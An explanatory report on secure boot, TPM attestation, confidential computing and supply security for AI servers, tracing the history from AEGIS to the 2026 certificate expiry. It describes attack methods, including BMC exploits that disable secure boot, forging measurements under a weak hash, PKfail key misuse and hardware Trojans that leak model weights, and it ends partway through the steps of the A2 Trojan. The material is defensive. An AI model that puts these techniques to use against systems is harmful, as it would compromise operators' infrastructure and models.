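# Secure boot, trusted hardware and supply security for AI chips and computing power

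## What secure boot, attestation and supply security mean for an AI server

An AI server is a computer built to train or run AI models. It contains one or two ordinary processors, a set of AI accelerators (chips built or adapted for AI calculations, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs), and the switches and network cards that connect the accelerators. Its owner faces two kinds of risk. Someone may have tampered with the hardware, or with the software beneath the operating system, so that the server leaks or falsifies what it computes. The owner may also lose access to the chips, updates or rented computing power they rely on.

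Engineers protect AI servers against tampering with secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage checks the digital signature of the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. They combine this with attestation, in which a device sends a remote party a signed report to prove which hardware and software it is running. To guard against a supply cut-off, governments and operators assess who makes a part, who else could make it, and who could forbid its sale. Different experts usually handle tampering and supply, but a Chinese AI requirement of February 2024 covers both in one clause.

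### The parts of a server and what an intruder gains from each

Firmware is low-level software, stored on a chip or board, that runs before and beneath the operating system. Many components of a modern AI server have their own firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, the release notes for one of its AI servers, lists 21 kinds of component with separate firmware versions. They include the main processor's start-up firmware, the GPUs, the chips that connect the GPUs, several network cards, the solid-state drives and the power supplies.

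The main processor offers the most direct route to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model. In ordinary operation, the weights are unencrypted in the server's main memory, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The host operating system can read them there, as can the hypervisor, the program that divides one server among several virtual machines. Malicious firmware running beneath those programs has at least as much access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This offers only limited reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

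Accelerators compute the model's answers, so anyone who controls the accelerators controls those answers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes how malicious circuits in accelerators could corrupt a model, insert a backdoor or extract information. It also cites the Hermes attack, in which an attacker with physical access taps the unencrypted link between the processor and the GPU and recovers an entire neural network from the traffic.

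Prompts and answers pass through the server's network cards, many of which can read and write main memory without going through the processor. *Base Boot Security Requirements* (2025), a specification from the chip designer Arm, warns that an attacker who abuses this access during start-up can compromise the code that the system's security depends on. A unit that confines each device to its own region of memory can prevent this, provided the firmware switches it on early enough.

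The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that lets administrators restart, repair and update the machine remotely. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, notes that BMCs work even when the system is shut down, and that a vulnerable one can give an intruder a foothold to run code before the operating system starts. Because the BMC keeps its firmware in its own storage, wiping the drives and reinstalling the operating system does not remove code an intruder has put in that firmware. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, demonstrated in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware on rented cloud servers could remain after one customer left and affect the next.

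NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* gives some idea of how hard it is to break into a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). The company's security researchers examined one widely deployed BMC firmware package without access to its source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. From the BMC they reached the server's operating system without any user's password, and they confirmed that they could turn secure boot off.

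### From power-on to a loaded model

Software alone cannot verify that the layers beneath it are sound. Malicious code that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can disable it, and *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) gives this as the reason the computer industry moved part of the verification into hardware. Any such check must start from a root of trust, a small protected component that the system has to trust without checking. Large servers have several roots of trust. For example, the DGX B300 has separate ones for the BMC, the main processor's firmware and the tray that holds the GPUs.

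The BMC starts first, as soon as the server receives power, according to the US government guidance quoted in iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. The main processor starts by running a short program from a boot ROM, a memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This program loads the first piece of replaceable firmware, which prepares the memory and attached devices and loads a bootloader. The bootloader loads the operating system or hypervisor. The accelerators have their own start-up process. Finally, the program that will answer users' requests copies the model weights from storage onto the accelerators.

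Secure boot adds a check at each of these hand-overs. A program's publisher signs it with a private key, and the stage before it verifies the signature with the matching public key before handing over control. Under Arm's specification, a component that fails "must not continue to load or execute", and no one can override this, even a person standing at the machine. The boot ROM checks the first firmware, that firmware checks the next program, and so on up to the operating system, in what engineers call the chain of trust. There have been long disputes over who holds the signing keys on ordinary computers.

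In measured boot, each stage computes a hash (a short fingerprint of fixed length) of the next stage and records it in protected storage before handing over control. The storage is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware module that holds boot measurements and keys and signs attestations. Osborn and Challener consider measured boot much more comprehensive than the form of secure boot that Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, in which the firmware only verified the bootloader's signature. This is a fair point, since measurements can cover settings as well as programs. But measured boot does not stop any software from running, so it offers protection only if someone checks the measurements and acts on them.

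Attestation sends the record to a remote party, called the verifier, that can act on it. The verifier first sends the server a random number. The TPM combines this number with its stored measurements and signs the result with a key that it uses only for this purpose. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of software it knows to be good. Because the random number is new each time, an intruder cannot pass off a report from before the machine was compromised as current.

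### A worked example with one altered byte

A TPM keeps its measurements in registers that no software can set directly. Software can only extend a register, by this rule:

new register value = hash(old register value || hash of next stage)

The sign || joins two values in order, so 37 || 45 is 3745. The register is zero at power-on.

The rule can be checked by hand with small numbers. Suppose each program is two bytes long and can be read as a whole number, and let the "hash" of a number be its remainder after division by 97, written with two digits. The firmware is 1201, the bootloader 4410 and the operating system 7380, so their hashes are 37, 45 and 08. The first step hashes 0037 to get 37, the second hashes 3745 to get 59, and the third hashes 5908 to get 88. The verifier has already calculated 88 from clean copies of the three programs.

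Now an intruder changes the last byte of the bootloader by one, so that 4410 becomes 4411.

| Stage | Clean program and its hash | Register | Altered program and its hash | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | | 00 | | 00 |
| Firmware | 1201, hash 37 | 37 | 1201, hash 37 | 37 |
| Bootloader | 4410, hash 45 | 59 | 4411, hash 46 | 60 |
| Operating system | 7380, hash 08 | 88 | 7380, hash 08 | 91 |

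The intruder changed only the bootloader, but that was enough to make the final value 91. The firmware measured the bootloader before running it, so the altered code could not hide the change. The final value also depends on the loading order. If the clean operating system loaded before the clean bootloader, the register would end at 14.

Suppose the model's owner stores the weights on this server in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. When the server requests the key, the verifier sends its random number, receives a signed report containing 91 instead of the expected 88, and withholds the key. The server may keep running with the intruder inside it, but the weights on its disk stay unreadable. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a commercial design in which a key-release service provides the model key only after the hardware and software have passed attestation.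 A TPM can do something similar without a remote verifier by "sealing" a key so that it works only while the registers hold chosen values. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption works this way.

The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so the altered bootloader could quickly find a false measurement that hides the change. The bootloader measures the operating system, and it could report 05 instead of the true hash, 08. The register would then turn 6005 into 88, and the verifier would not detect the change. Arm requires SHA-256 or a stronger hash function, which has at least 2^256 possible values, far too many for a blind search. Arm also requires a log of the individual measurements, which a verifier can use to recompute the register and see that the bootloader was the stage that changed.

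With secure boot on, the altered bootloader should have failed its signature check and never run. The measurements matter when someone has bypassed secure boot, perhaps through the BMC. Arm therefore has the firmware measure the secure boot settings too, so that turning secure boot off also changes a register.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who issued a program and that nobody has changed it since, but the program may still have many security flaws. *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login in MegaRAC, a line of BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). On 25 June 2025 CISA added it to the list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting, and Eclypsium believes it may be the first BMC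 flaw on that list. The flaw was in the vendor's own code, so checking the vendor's signature would not have revealed it.

After a firmware flaw is fixed, an intruder can still try to reinstall the old version, because its signature remains valid. Anti-rollback stops a device from loading older, vulnerable firmware, and Arm requires its firmware update process to support it. Operators also have to install the fix, and CISA observes that they often overlook BMC firmware updates. The work is tedious, and NVIDIA says a recent round of updates to the DGX B300's motherboard components takes 1 hour 49 minutes when administrators apply them one after another.

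Code signatures don't verify the circuits that run the code. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) used a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a device, to steal a model's weights from a wireless device with an AI accelerator. The Trojan hid the weights in the device's normal radio transmissions, and a second device nearby collected all of them. The team demonstrated the attack on hardware with four models. Such an attack could work even if all the firmware on the victim's device were genuine. However, a data-centre server is a different target, and the attacker must first get the circuit into the device, which is difficult.

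Boot measurements also go out of date, because they describe programs as they were when loaded. If an intruder later breaks into the running model server through a bug in its code, the boot registers don't change, and a new attestation report based on them still shows no problem. Arm states that compliance with its specification shows that a platform implements the security features according to standards, but gives no assurance that the platform is secure. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), written for NIST, asks manufacturers for ways to detect unauthorised firmware changes and recover from them, as well as ways to prevent them.

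### Keeping the weights from the operator

Secure boot also leaves a large gap for AI, because the operator of a rented server can run a properly signed hypervisor and use it to read the customer's weights out of memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. It is a part of a processor isolated by hardware so that even the operator's system software cannot read or alter what runs inside. In the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, the hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects tampering with that memory. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote party can trace the signature back to the manufacturer's root of trust. Confidential computing is the use of TEEs to protect data and programs, including model weights, while they are being processed.

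AI security specialists consider confidential computing important. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and confidential computing came fourth. The AI company Anthropic is researching its use for the Claude models, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons.

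NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the limits of this protection. It does not cover vulnerable code inside the protected area or an application that logs users' prompts. An attacker who controls the key-release service can defeat it, and one who exploits side channels (clues such as timing or power use) or physically attacks the hardware might also be able to. The customer still has to trust the operator for availability, because an operator who cannot read a model can still switch off the server.

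### Genuine chips and available chips

Chip makers, software vendors and the governments that license exports can also leave customers without working machines, and on a much larger scale. Signature checks and encrypted memory do not prevent this, so the term "supply security" covers two different kinds of assurance.

Supply-chain integrity is assurance that a component is genuine and that nobody altered it on its way to the user. If someone in a warehouse swaps a server's network card for a doctored one, the server's integrity is compromised even if it arrives on time. NIST has published a practice guide on validating the integrity of computing devices, with tools from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and others. Such tools let a buyer compare the parts in a delivered machine with the manufacturer's signed record of what it built.

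Supply continuity is assurance that chips, software or computing power will remain available, whatever might interrupt them. A buyer whose chips are all genuine and untampered with may still be unable to get more, for example if the only factory making that accelerator shuts down after an earthquake, or if its government bans the export. Buying from several suppliers would reduce this risk, but it may not be possible. Jim Montgomery of the security company TXOne told the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering that the problem may never go away completely, because so few companies make certain components.

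The two aims can conflict. For the MegaRAC flaw, the official US instruction was to apply the vendor's mitigations, or to stop using the product if there were none. That is sound advice for a buyer with alternatives, but NVIDIA describes AMI's BMC firmware as widely deployed across the industry. An operator whose servers all ran it, and who had no fix, would have had to either keep running vulnerable servers or shut them all down.

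Supply security is harder when the buyer suspects that the only available supplier is malicious. The buyer must either reject the chips and go without computing power, or accept them and risk the system's integrity. Attestation helps little here because its chain of evidence ends in a key that belongs to the manufacturer. It can prove that the chip came from that manufacturer, but not that the manufacturer is trustworthy.

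Secure boot can deepen a customer's dependence on the server's maker. A server that accepts only firmware signed by its maker is well protected against forged updates, but it will also reject a firmware fix from anyone else, even if the maker goes out of business or its government forbids it to serve that customer.

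## Secure boot on ordinary computers: design, disputes and failures since 1997

For decades, researchers worked on securing operating systems but assumed that the programs that start them could be trusted. In 1997 Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, showed how to secure those programs on an ordinary PC. Much of the later trouble with secure boot came from its keys. People argued for years over who should hold them, and some manufacturers failed to keep them secret.

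### AEGIS, the 1997 design

The three researchers, at the University of Pennsylvania, called their design AEGIS. It divides start-up into levels. Level 0 is a small part of the BIOS (the PC's start-up firmware) together with an added memory card, and the design simply trusts it. Above it come the rest of the BIOS, the firmware on expansion cards, the program that loads the operating system, and the operating system. Before a new level runs, a lower one hashes it and checks the hash against a stored signature. If I(i) is the integrity of level i, L(i) is its code and V(i) is the check that level i performs, then

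I(0) = true

I(i+1) = I(i) and V(i) applied to L(i+1)

A level is therefore sound only if every check beneath it succeeded. On a real PC, however, the BIOS calls each expansion card and then takes back control, so it has to check the boot program as well as the cards.

These checks added little to a PC's start-up time, even on a 90 MHz Pentium. The processor could hash about 13 million bytes a second, so hashing a 1,352-kilobyte operating system kernel took roughly 0.105 seconds, and verifying the signature took another 0.0086 seconds. Arbaugh and colleagues estimated 0.1665 seconds for the whole chain. They seem to have counted only one signature check for three expansion cards, and counting all three raises the total to about 0.18 seconds.

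When a check fails, a computer can warn the user and carry on, refuse to run the component, or repair it. A warning may not stop malicious code from running. Refusal is safer, but it lets an attacker disable a machine by damaging one component. AEGIS therefore repairs the component. It replaces a damaged part of the BIOS with the copy on the memory card. For later components, it starts a small recovery system that fetches a verified copy from a trusted computer on the network. *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process* (Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, 1998) presented a prototype that was working by March 1998.

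AEGIS also raised the question of who controls a computer, because a new expansion card or operating system would fail its check until an administrator installed a signature for it. The team planned to rely on a certificate system that Microsoft and Verisign were setting up.

### The first TPMs

The computer industry first took a different approach, a standard security chip for PCs. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard (HP), IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in 1999 to agree on one. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over the work in 2003. IBM was already selling PCs with its own chip, which David Safford of IBM's research division described as basically a smart card on the motherboard (Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*).

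The standard chip became the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Unlike AEGIS, it does not stop any program from running.

According to the book chapter *History of the TPM*, the chip had to be very cheap, so its designers moved everything they could into software. The first widely deployed version, TPM 1.1b, came out in 2003. IBM fitted it first, HP and Dell soon followed, and by 2005 it was difficult to find a business PC without a TPM. Some years later, most servers had one too. But for a long time, few owners had any software that used it.

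TPM 1.2 depended throughout on one hash function, SHA-1. Around 2005 cryptographers published the first significant attack on it. The attack did not affect the way TPMs used SHA-1, but the group expected stronger attacks and started on TPM 2.0, which lets manufacturers change the hash function without a new specification.

The TCG deliberately did not require the chip to withstand physical attack. It left that to manufacturers, as something on which they could compete.

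### The dispute over who controls the machine

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, put a first version of *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) online in June 2002. Palladium was Microsoft's plan to add isolated memory and a protected software layer to Windows. A fuller version, *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), argued that the TCG's design would take ultimate control of a PC from its owner and give it to whoever wrote its software.

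Anderson's main argument was economic. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office could install a rival program, train its staff and convert its files. But if a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would need each client's permission to move those documents to the new program. Anderson expected such firms to stay with Microsoft and pay more. An owner could switch the chip off, but would then lose the keys to any protected files.

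Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he warned that some versions would make it impossible to install free operating systems, and that a company or government could order every computer to refuse to display a particular document.

Safford replied that the critics had confused the TCPA chip, Palladium, and digital rights management (DRM), the technical limits on copying music and films. Anderson had written that the chip takes control when a PC starts and checks each program before running it. Safford called this completely false, saying that the chip only answers requests and cannot control what runs. Safford was right, and Anderson's 2003 version describes the current chip as a passive monitor. In *Safford II* (2002), the Stanford Center for Internet and Society also judged that the reply had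 cleared up some misconceptions.

The two men also disagreed about the security of the wires between the chip and the processor. Anderson thought anyone with tools and patience could read data from them. Safford answered that private keys never leave the chip unencrypted, and that the TCPA had designed the chip to protect against outside attackers, not the computer's owner. Researchers later captured disk-encryption keys on their way from a TPM to the processor, which supported Anderson's view. But the TPM had released those keys, whereas Safford was talking about the private keys it keeps inside.

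Arbaugh, whose AEGIS paper Anderson credited with the idea of a trusted start-up for modern machines, also found fault with the TCPA. In *The TCPA; What's wrong; What's right and what to do about*, Arbaugh (2002) called the specification "unacceptable" as it stood, but saw great promise in the technology. Arbaugh asked for better privacy and for owners to be able to load their own root certificates and disable the chip completely. Safford replied that owners could already disable or even unplug IBM's chip, and could load or delete every key except the one that identifies it. In response to complaints from privacy groups, the TCG added a method to TPM 1.2 that lets a chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is.

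The most careful criticism was *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Schoen accepted that the new PCs would run existing software and that the hardware had security benefits, but objected mainly to remote attestation. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers could use another browser and have it pose as Microsoft's. With attestation, a bank could detect this and turn them away. The designers answered that attestation was voluntary. Schoen thought this unrealistic, since people who refused could lose access to services they needed.

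Schoen proposed a remedy called Owner Override. An owner physically at the computer could make it sign any report the owner chose, even a false one. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. But other people could no longer rely on a computer's reports unless they trusted its owner, a drawback Schoen accepted.

Owner Override would have too serious a drawback for AI. A company that puts its model weights on a rented server needs evidence that the server's owner cannot forge, and Owner Override would let the owner forge it. Confidential computing depends on preventing such forgery, a protection that Schoen wanted to remove from home PCs.

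The critics' fears have come true only in part. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman concluded that the TPMs then in PCs were "not dangerous", because companies enforced DRM in other ways. A 2022 postscript reversed this judgement because TPM 2.0 supports remote attestation and Google's attestation service already stopped some banking apps from working on a modified version of Android. Dave Grawrock, who chaired the group that wrote the TPM specification, still describes the early opposition as "fearmongering" in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025). That seems fair for the warnings that PCs would refuse to run free software, but Schoen's worry that services would turn people away describes the Android case well.

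### UEFI Secure Boot and its four key stores

On PCs and most servers, UEFI Secure Boot stops untrusted programs before they run, which a TPM cannot do. UEFI, the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface, is the industry standard that replaced the BIOS. Secure Boot entered the standard in 2006, according to the US National Security Agency's manual *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). It became common after Microsoft required it on new PCs sold with Windows 8, released in 2012.

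The firmware keeps four stores of certificates and hashes.

| Store | What it is for | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | Authorises changes to the key exchange keys. Each machine has only one. | The computer's maker |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Authorise changes to the two lists below | Microsoft, often with the maker |
| Allowed list (db) | Identifies software that may run | Holders of the keys above |
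| Revocation list (dbx) | Identifies software that must not run | Holders of the keys above |

The platform key and key exchange keys never vouch for a boot program directly. When the firmware is about to run one, it consults the two lists in this order:

1. If the revocation list contains the program's hash, or a certificate that validates its signature, the firmware refuses to run it.
2. Otherwise, if the allowed list contains its hash or a certificate that validates its signature, the firmware runs it.
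3. If the program matches neither list, the firmware refuses to run it.

Suppose Microsoft learns that a bootloader it once signed has a dangerous flaw. It issues an update to the revocation list, signed with its key exchange key. The firmware verifies that signature and adds the bootloader's hash to the list. The next time the machine tries to start with that bootloader, the firmware finds the hash at step 1 and refuses to run it, even though a certificate on the allowed list still validates the bootloader's signature.

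The firmware applies these checks to drivers for storage, graphics and network cards, and then to the bootloader. A failed check does not always stop the machine from starting. If a storage controller is blocked, for example, the machine can start without it if it has another disk. The bootloader must then continue the checks itself, usually by verifying the operating system's kernel. The NSA notes that some machines set to start quickly skip checks on components that have not changed or that they use often.

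PC makers decide how many platform keys to create. According to Manan and van der Hoeven's *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance*, a separate key for every PC limits the damage from a leak but leaves the maker with a huge number of keys to manage. One key for the whole company is simplest, but if it leaks, every PC the company has made becomes vulnerable.

UEFI Secure Boot does not verify the first firmware that runs, since that firmware performs the checks. Manan and van der Hoeven refer manufacturers to other standards for verifying it. Processor makers also offer features that start the chain of checks in hardware, such as Boot Guard, which Intel (2026) describes as "hardware-based boot integrity". A TPM does not guarantee that Secure Boot is on. Administrators sometimes assume that disk encryption or attestation includes Secure Boot, and the NSA warns them to check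 separately.

### Microsoft's signatures and Linux

PC makers put Microsoft's certificates on the allowed list because they wanted their machines to run Windows. In 2011 Matthew Garrett, then a developer at the Linux company Red Hat, pointed out that a PC with only Microsoft's and its maker's keys would not start an ordinary copy of Linux. This made Stallman's warning about free operating systems look more plausible.

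Microsoft replied that PC makers could let owners turn Secure Boot off. Its Windows 8 certification rules required makers of PCs with Intel-compatible processors to provide an off switch and let owners install their own keys, but forbade an off switch on devices with Arm processors. With Windows 10, Microsoft let manufacturers of Intel-compatible PCs decide whether to include an off switch.

Linux distributors did not want to tell every new user to disable a security feature, and they could hardly persuade every PC maker to add their certificates. They settled on a small program called Shim, which starts on almost any PC because Microsoft signs it. Shim contains the distributor's own certificate and uses it to check the Linux bootloader. It also keeps its own versions of the allowed and revocation lists, and distributors and owners can add certificates to these without involving Microsoft.

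This works well in practice, but Microsoft must sign each new version of Shim, which some Linux developers resented. In 2013 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, rejected a proposal to make the kernel itself accept keys in a Microsoft-signed format. An organisation that doesn't want to rely on Microsoft can replace the keys on its own machines. The NSA says this is challenging to configure and maintain, and thinks most owners find Microsoft's decisions good enough.

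### What cloud companies built for themselves

Cloud companies run large numbers of servers and rent many of them to strangers. They had the money and expertise to build their own root of trust. In 2017 Google announced Titan, a security chip it had designed for its own servers. Titan sits between a server's boot firmware and the components that read it. The rest of the machine cannot start until Titan has checked its own code and then the boot firmware. Titan also gives each server a cryptographic identity, which Google's systems can verify before they trust the machine.

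Microsoft announced Project Cerberus in the same year and offered the design to other companies through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. A Cerberus chip controls access to the memory that holds a component's firmware, and can check that firmware and report on it. Microsoft intended Cerberus for motherboards, network cards, accelerators and other components.

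With these chips, the cloud companies kept control for themselves. They own the machines and decide which firmware is genuine. Their customers must trust that decision unless attestation gives them independent evidence.

In its 2018 guidelines on firmware resiliency, NIST recommended that devices be able to protect their firmware, detect corruption and recover from it. A device should accept only authenticated updates and block other changes to its code and critical settings. It should verify its firmware before running it and, if the firmware is corrupted, restore a clean copy, either automatically or on an administrator's command. The guidelines cover many components besides the main processor, including GPUs, network cards, drives and baseboard management controllers (BMCs).

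UEFI Secure Boot provides some of the protection and detection in NIST's guidelines, but when a check fails, it mostly blocks the program from running. NIST's recovery step brought back the repair that AEGIS had offered two decades earlier. This is especially useful in a data centre, where sending technicians to thousands of machines that won't start would be very disruptive. The guidelines are not binding, and they do not prevent mistakes in the code that carries out the checks.

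### BootHole and BlackLotus

The best-known attacks on Secure Boot exploited genuine, signed programs rather than breaking the signatures. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader that most Linux systems use. A malformed settings file could make GRUB run an attacker's code before the operating system started. Developers corrected this implementation error in new versions, but the old versions still had valid signatures, so Microsoft and others also had to revoke many copies of GRUB. Some older machines lacked the memory for all the new entries on the revocation list.

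BlackLotus, a criminal product that security researchers analysed publicly in 2023, exploited a similar weakness. It is a bootkit, a malicious program that runs before the operating system and can persist in the boot process. It used a flaw in a signed Windows bootloader to get past Secure Boot, then installed its own chain of boot programs. According to the NSA, infected machines still reported that Secure Boot was on and enforcing.

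Microsoft had already fixed the original flaw when BlackLotus appeared, but the vulnerable bootloaders were still valid, and there were too many to fit on many devices' revocation lists. Microsoft eventually addressed the threat with patches and new checks in the bootloader. The original flaw was again an implementation error, but the long delay shows a weakness in the design, which relied on revocations being few enough to fit in a small memory.

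### LogoFAIL

In December 2023 the firmware-security company Binarly described a group of flaws it named LogoFAIL. Many computers show the manufacturer's logo when they start, and their firmware contains code to read the image file. Binarly found errors in this code from all three major independent firmware suppliers, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. On affected machines that let users change the logo, an attacker could use a specially made image to take control of the start-up process before Secure Boot checked the bootloader.

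The faulty image readers were a large implementation failure because the same suppliers write firmware for most PC brands. The design also failed, because signature checks on these machines covered programs but not the logo, which was only a picture. But an attacker can exploit any file that firmware reads if the code that reads it has a flaw. Protection that begins in hardware, such as Boot Guard, did not help where the image was outside the area it verified.

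### PKfail

An attacker could exploit PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, without finding a flaw in any program. AMI had given computer makers sample firmware with a test platform key, whose name included a warning not to trust it. The makers should have replaced it with their own secret key, but many shipped it. Someone later posted the private half of one such key on the internet, protected only by a four-character password.

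Binarly examined tens of thousands of firmware images and found test keys in more than 10% of them. Among images from the most recent four years, the share was still 8%. Binarly's list of affected models had almost 900 entries, including servers, and the firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024. Anyone with a machine's private platform key and administrator access can add a new key exchange key and then put malicious software on the allowed list, so that Secure Boot keeps running but accepts that software.

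This was a failure of key management, and the design made it worse because a single platform key can serve any number of machines. Manan and van der Hoeven had warned manufacturers about this. A manufacturer that shares its platform key with competitors no longer controls its own computers, even if attackers do not have the private key. The count includes every non-production key that Binarly found, so it does not mean that attackers held the private keys for all these machines.

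### Flaws in baseboard management controllers

Secure Boot on the main processor does not check the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC). The login flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware was an implementation error. It matters for AI because some affected machines were GPU servers. Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, confirmed it on HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs for training and running large models.

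Some BMCs have also failed to check firmware signatures properly. NVIDIA's security researchers found that some servers from Supermicro, a major maker of GPU servers, could accept altered BMC firmware as genuine. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. That September, Binarly reported that attackers could get around the fix, and that a related flaw also defeated the BMC's hardware root of trust on at least one model. The cryptography was sound, but the firmware image could influence which parts of itself the BMC verified. This is also an implementation failure, but it is harder for the owner to deal with because an intruder may be able to keep malicious BMC firmware in place through later updates.

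### The certificates that expired in 2026

The certificates Microsoft issued in 2011 for the first Secure Boot PCs had fixed lifetimes. The page *CVE-2026-21265 Secure Boot Certificate Expiration Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* reproduces Microsoft's expiration dates.

| Certificate from 2011 | What Microsoft used it to sign | Expiry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange key | Changes to the allowed and revocation lists | 24 June |
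| UEFI certificate | Other companies' bootloaders, including Shim, and firmware on add-in cards | 27 June |
| Windows certificate | The Windows bootloader | 19 October |

An existing machine still starts after its Secure Boot certificates expire, because UEFI firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a boot program. But Microsoft now signs new bootloaders and revocations under certificates from 2023, and a machine without those certificates cannot use either. It therefore cannot block future bootkits like BlackLotus, and new versions of Linux may not start on it.

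Microsoft could not make the change alone, because only the holder of the platform key, normally the computer's maker, can authorise a new key exchange key. An old machine whose maker has closed or stopped supporting it may therefore never receive one, unless its owner installs the keys by hand. Microsoft's advisory also warned that defects in some firmware could cause the certificate update to fail or behave unpredictably.

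Arm has recommended the 2023 certificates since its December 2024 specification. In July 2025 it added a requirement about attacks on the wires connecting a TPM, the weakness that Anderson and Safford argued about in 2002.

The NSA published its guidance in December 2025, six months before the first certificate expired. The agency advises organisations to test new machines on delivery to confirm that Secure Boot is on and enforcing, that the expected certificates from 2011 and 2023 are present, and that none is a test certificate. The news site ExecutiveGov reported that the NSA had earlier told administrators in the US defence sector to customise Secure Boot rather than disable it when it caused compatibility problems.

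The NSA also says that an empty revocation list does not necessarily indicate a problem. Eclypsium disagrees and lists a lack of meaningful entries as one of the serious weaknesses it sees in organisations. The company sells products that find such weaknesses, but BootHole and BlackLotus support its view, since a machine with no revocations still accepts the old, vulnerable bootloaders.

The NSA recommends restoring the factory certificates for most faulty configurations. That will not help a machine with PKfail, because its factory settings contain the test key. Its owner has to install either new firmware from the manufacturer or a new platform key.

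## How chip supply became a security question, 2018–2023

Secure boot relies on the assumptions that the hardware beneath the first firmware is what its designer intended and that the owner could buy it. Between 2018 and 2023, governments began to doubt both. A disputed news story about spy chips drew public attention to tampering, and a worldwide chip shortage followed by American export controls drew public attention to supply interruptions.

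### The Supermicro story

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese agents had planted chips on Supermicro's server motherboards. The chips were about the size of a grain of rice and supposedly sent data to the Chinese military (Krebs, 2018). Amazon reportedly found the first ones in 2015 while considering whether to buy Elemental Technologies, a video-compression start-up (AIwire, *Bloomberg*, 2018).

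Bloomberg had 17 anonymous sources in the affected companies and the US government, but only some described the attack in detail. In the passage that Gruber (2018) quoted, one official and two people inside Amazon's cloud business explained at length how the attack worked at Amazon. Three Apple insiders and four officials confirmed that Apple was a victim.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually plain terms. Apple said it had investigated repeatedly and found "absolutely no evidence". *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018) noted that by 24 October all three had called for a retraction and no one had corroborated the claim. In December Supermicro told customers that an outside firm had found no malicious hardware in its current or older motherboards, according to a Reuters report quoted in iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers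 used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). Inspecting some boards cannot rule out tampering with others, but the result is evidence against a large-scale attack.

Fox Business noted in *Chinese spying microchips found in Apple, Amazon computers* that Apple had removed Supermicro's servers in 2015 and dropped the company a year later. This is weak evidence of spying microchips, since companies change suppliers for many reasons.

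In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security expert Schneier (2018) called the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened. Schneier argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of motherboards, a photograph of one would have appeared, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. The flaws researchers later found in Supermicro's baseboard management controllers support the second argument, because an intruder who can install altered firmware does not need an extra chip.

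Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up about two and a half years later. AppleInsider's *SuperMicro server spy chip story returns, with no more proof than before* found nothing in it to corroborate the original. No one has publicly produced one of the chips, so the story remains unproved and is probably wrong, at least as an account of mass tampering.

### A malicious circuit in one gate

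A hardware Trojan inside a chip is much harder to find than an implant on a motherboard, which is an extra part that an inspector might notice. Most chip designers have to trust someone else's factory not to add a Trojan. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) showed how little a dishonest factory would have to change to add one.

Earlier designs for hidden Trojans used a digital counter, which waited for a rare series of events before it attacked. Such a counter needs hundreds of logic gates, and an inspector may see them. The Michigan team replaced the counter with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a few transistors. Their attack has four steps:

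1. The factory puts the small circuit in an empty space on the finished chip layout and connects it to a nearby wire.
2. Each time the wire switches between 0 and 1, the capacitor takes a little charge. The charge also leaks away steadily.
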